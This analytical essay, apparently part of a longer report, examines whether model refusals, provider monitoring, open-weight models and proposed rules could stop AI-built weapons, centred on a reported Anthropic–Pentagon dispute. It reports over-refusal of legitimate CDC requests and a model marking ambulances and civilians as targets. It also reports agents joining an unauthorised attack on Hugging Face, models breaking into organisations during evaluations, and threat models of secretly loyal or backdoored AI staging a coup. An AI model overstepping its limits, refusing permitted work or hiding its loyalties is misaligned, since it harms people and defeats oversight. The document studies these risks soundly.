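If one in 10,000 projects asking for this kind of software were a weapon, and a filter blocked 90% of the weapons and 1% of everything else, only about one in 112 blocked projects would be a weapon. These figures are invented, but wrongly blocking customers is a real problem. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this.

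An agent that runs more of the project has more chances to learn its purpose. On the strong reading of the argument, where no humans build the weapon, some agent has to put all the parts together and test them. That agent would be about as well placed to object as a human test engineer. On the weak reading, people can keep that work for themselves and give the agents tasks that look ordinary. A missing authorization check is especially hard to notice because the design of a new weapon may never have included one, whereas the consultant in Mali had to get a warrant requirement removed from a surveillance system.

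A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. In a late 2026 test described in NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, the evaluation company Vals AI showed models computer-generated drone views of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Given a plain request, Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. No classifier blocked any response. A spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* said that such uses clearly broke Anthropic's rules, that the company had banned users for them, and that it was already developing more safeguards.

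The test shows how quickly a model's willingness to help can change, but not how often it would decline to write a weapon's software, because marking a picture is not engineering. On satellite images, Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6% of its responses, while Opus 5.5, released ten months later, did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers connect the increase in Anthropic's models to the company's new constitution, which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness, although other changes in training could also explain it. If a society relied on models to refuse, a developer could change that protection with each release, perhaps without meaning to.

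### Monitoring and account bans

Even if the model complies, its provider can intervene. Anthropic monitors how people use its services and can warn them, limit their access or close their accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced new classifiers to block weapons development and surveillance. The company may have designed them for weapons software more than for pictures, which would explain why the Vals researchers never encountered one.

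Bans can come after a project is well under way. The Yemen cell had already test-fired a rocket, and the Chinese researcher planning attacks on air defences had reached a twelfth version of the software. A ban does more damage when the staff can't continue without the model, so the more a builder replaces engineers with a provider's AI agents, the more that provider can disrupt the work.

A provider can refuse to support weapons work only if it can see what the customer is doing. It can monitor a freelancer's account, but a government may run the model on its own classified systems, where the provider might not see how it is used.

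### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The company's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it had no technical means of enforcing them.

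In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, and argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

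Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he made formal on 3 March. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and accepted "any lawful use".

In February, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not, so it is not evidence that anyone was planning to build such weapons.

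According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Michael treated this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and listed it among the reasons for the designation. A government that objects so strongly to a company approving exceptions would be unlikely to give one a role in an authorization check.

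Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and struck down the designation under one law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers risks from "any person".

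Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear deaths if a model refused during an operation, whether or not its developer meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

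On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In late November, the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

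### What a provider can withhold from a government

Neither ruling gives a provider a veto. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and the Pentagon had others available. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports on records of the military's close relationship with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. In Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, the Pentagon's technology chief says the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September.

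The Pentagon therefore needed about half a year to move work to other suppliers after the refusal. It didn't lose Claude straight away, because a deployed model keeps working until somebody replaces it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic drew more attention to the Pentagon's demands than an engineer who resigned probably would have. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could also afford to refuse, whereas a smaller provider might have given in. It told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom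 Bunker.

The dispute was also mostly about running weapons and surveillance, not engineering. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Whether and how that fits with "any lawful use" depends on the contracts' wording. Either way, a ban on directing a weapon does not obviously prevent anyone from using the same model to design one.

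In November, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. The public usage policy does forbid it, and that policy applies to any defence contractor using the ordinary service. The Pentagon's terms were looser, and Anthropic had offered to drop all but two limits. A head of state who wanted a replacement weapon might therefore have more trouble getting AI to a contractor's engineers than to the government's.

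The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from building refusals into their models. Mondaq reports that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions hinder it. A developer that offered the Pentagon a law-following AI agent would have to consider that risk, although O'Keefe and colleagues think it most important for AI agents to follow the law when they work for the government.

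### Whoever holds the weights

Someone with an open-weight model needs no provider's permission, and no provider can monitor their use or cut off their access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that small, a builder refused by every provider can wait about four months for an open-weight model that matches the closed ones, which is a short delay for a project that takes 18 months.

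The gap is probably larger for some kinds of work. Kimi K3 was far behind Anthropic's best models at steering a simulated drone into a vehicle. A small cell might also struggle to pay for the computers that the largest models need. But open-weight models are no less willing, at least to mark targets. In the Vals test, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its responses and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 78%, slightly more than Anthropic's models. If a closed model is too willing, its provider can retrain or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

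Executives and officials may have access to closed models without the usual restrictions. Forethought calls these "guardrail-free models" and wants security strong enough to keep even a company's senior executives from using them without authorization. Governments already get versions with looser rules. For example, the terms for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations.

The model is no longer an obstacle for someone with such access, so only the people who control the access or run the computers can refuse. There may be very few of them, so the chance that any of them objects may be small.

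### Weapons that the builder cannot check

Without engineers of his own, a builder who relies wholly on AI also cannot tell whether the finished weapon will follow his commands, follow somebody else's or fail. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Claude. Michael's memorandum warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and Judge Neomi Rao used the same phrase at the appeal hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so changing suppliers would not solve the problem.

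The Pentagon can test each new model before using it, but a ruler who has dismissed his engineers is in a weaker position, especially in relation to the company that made the agents. Forethought warns that a company's leaders could make AI systems secretly loyal to them, and that this loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next and end up in military systems. An AI company executive might then control a head of state's weapons. Forethought also considers a coup in which the AI has hidden aims of its own. Such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

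METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. METR judged that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, so the incidents are better evidence that agents may do things nobody ordered than that they secretly serve someone else.

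Ordinary mistakes could also ruin the builder's plan. In the Vals test, Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene. A ruler trying to persuade wavering soldiers to stay in their barracks could lose their support by attacking an ambulance.

This objection is strong against a plan to build a weapon with no people, but weaker against a ruler who keeps a dozen loyal engineers to read the code and run the trials. If each engineer has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing the project, the chance that none of them does is 78%. The risk also deters only a builder who understands it, and a weapon that disobeys its builder can still kill people.

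### Rules that Forethought proposes

Forethought's proposals include government oversight of AI weapons research, evaluations of models' ability to do military research, and using several independent AI suppliers. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would affect the three possible builders.

| Rule | Head of state | AI company executive | Small cell | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
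| Government oversight of AI weapons research | Stops him only if the legislature has its own access | Probably stops a large secret project | Little effect | The head of state can weaken the executive branch's share; the legislature controls its own |
| Evaluations of military research ability | Little effect | Give a warning if outsiders run them | Help if developers then restrict the model | The developer, unless a law requires them |
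| Several independent AI suppliers | Mixed | Prevent one company from having the only capable AI | No effect, or a slight help to the cell | The officials who buy the AI |

Oversight would work best against the AI company executive, because designing weapons in secret would take a lot of computing power. Forethought wants developers to share information about how they use their computing power, so an inspector could ask about a large unexplained project. Against a head of state, oversight has the same weakness as inspections of his factories, so it matters that Forethought wants the legislature, as well as the executive branch, to have its own technical experts.

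Evaluations alone don't stop anyone from using a model to build a weapon. Anthropic's simulated drone tests are an early example of such evaluations, and the company announced its new classifiers in the same post. If a test leads a developer to restrict a dangerous model, a small cell loses access to it, although an open-weight model may match it within months. A head of state can use the same results to decide which model to request.

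Having several suppliers protects against a company keeping the best AI for itself, but it also makes refusal less effective. When Anthropic explained its limits in February, Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. To make up for the engineers it replaced, a single model in the staffing example had to be 82% likely to refuse. If a builder can turn to three suppliers that decide independently, the same protection would require each to be 94% likely to refuse. With five suppliers, it would be 96%.

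Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed rules, but it thinks no one person could remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon were not technically enforced, and Hegseth needed only a memorandum, in January 2026, to demand "any lawful use" from every supplier. If a provider did build its terms into the model, the government might now exclude that provider for doing so.

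A limit on every supplier would prevent one company from taking on work that another had refused. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress passed a law requiring authorization checks, designing a weapon without one would be illegal, and a law-following agent from any company would have grounds to refuse. A president could rescind a Pentagon directive alone, but would need enough support in Congress to get the law repealed.
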